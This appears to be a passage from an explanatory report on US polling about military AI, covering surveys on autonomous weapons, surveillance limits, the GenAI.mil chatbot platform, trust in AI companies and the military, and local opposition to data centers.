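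Americans for Responsible Innovation announced that three quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. The group had asked people whether the military should have safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons "with no human oversight". That question combines two issues and is worded in a way that makes it hard to answer no. When the group asked only about limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools, 57% supported them. The group had also taken a side in the dispute, since one of its vice presidents had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

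Still, nearly half of 1,541 registered voters polled on 8–12 March sided with Anthropic over Hegseth, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). This probably reflects support for the limits more than trust in the industry. In a poll published on 30 September, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

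The Pentagon's argument about keeping up with adversaries changes some minds. In a 2025 survey, Gallup found that 48% opposed and 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but support rose to 53% if other countries developed them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that this matched how defense officials describe the AI race.

The Reagan Institute, which runs an annual defense survey, found a similar effect in 2025, according to Liberty Nation. The share of respondents who thought more AI in US military systems was a good idea rose from 27% to 38% after they heard that experts saw a strategic advantage in it.

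### How close the questions come to GenAI.mil

In March, before the launch, Economist/YouGov asked whether the U.S. military "using AI tools" would make the U.S. more safe or less safe. This is perhaps the closest poll question to GenAI.mil, though it covers military AI in general and not just office chatbots. The most common answer was "not sure", at 38%, while 25% said less safe, 22% said more safe, and 15% said it would make no difference. Neither side had a majority.

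The answers can't show what people would think of a chatbot that fills out travel forms. Respondents may have been thinking of drones, and they answered almost six months before ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil. The questions about targets and autonomous weapons are even less relevant to that kind of chatbot.

Quinnipiac's March question about trust is more relevant to office work, although it did not mention the military. In that poll, 76% of Americans said they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. Many of them might accept a chatbot's first draft of a report but would want someone to check it.

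In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked an open-ended question about AI in war, after telling people that Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had "blacklisted" it and signed with OpenAI instead. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* reports that opposition was the main theme of the answers, and that one man called OpenAI "traitors to humanity". The hostility is not surprising after that introduction, and it was about using AI for war rather than paperwork.

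A pollster could learn more by telling all respondents that GenAI.mil is a site for unclassified work but naming the suppliers to only half of them. Comparing the two halves would show how much of any opposition came from feelings about Musk or OpenAI.

### The wider mood

General polls published since the launch suggest that many Americans would be wary of it. In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but fewer than half said the same about competing with China, one of the Pentagon's main arguments for adopting AI.

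Confidence in the military has fallen too. Seck (2026), in *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*, reported in December that 41% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in it, down from 70% in 2018, though the decline began long before GenAI.mil. Several outlets used the name "Department of War" in their launch reports. In late July, YouGov found that 61% of 1,559 adult citizens disapproved of the name and 23% approved.

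Data centers may be the part of the administration's AI program that people least want near their homes. Michael said in June that he was worried about the "anti-data center movement" because the Pentagon needs more computing power. In Quinnipiac's March poll, even Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 56% to 34%. Opponents could choose from three reasons, and 72% picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll did not list air pollution, the subject of the NAACP's lawsuit over the turbines in Southaven.
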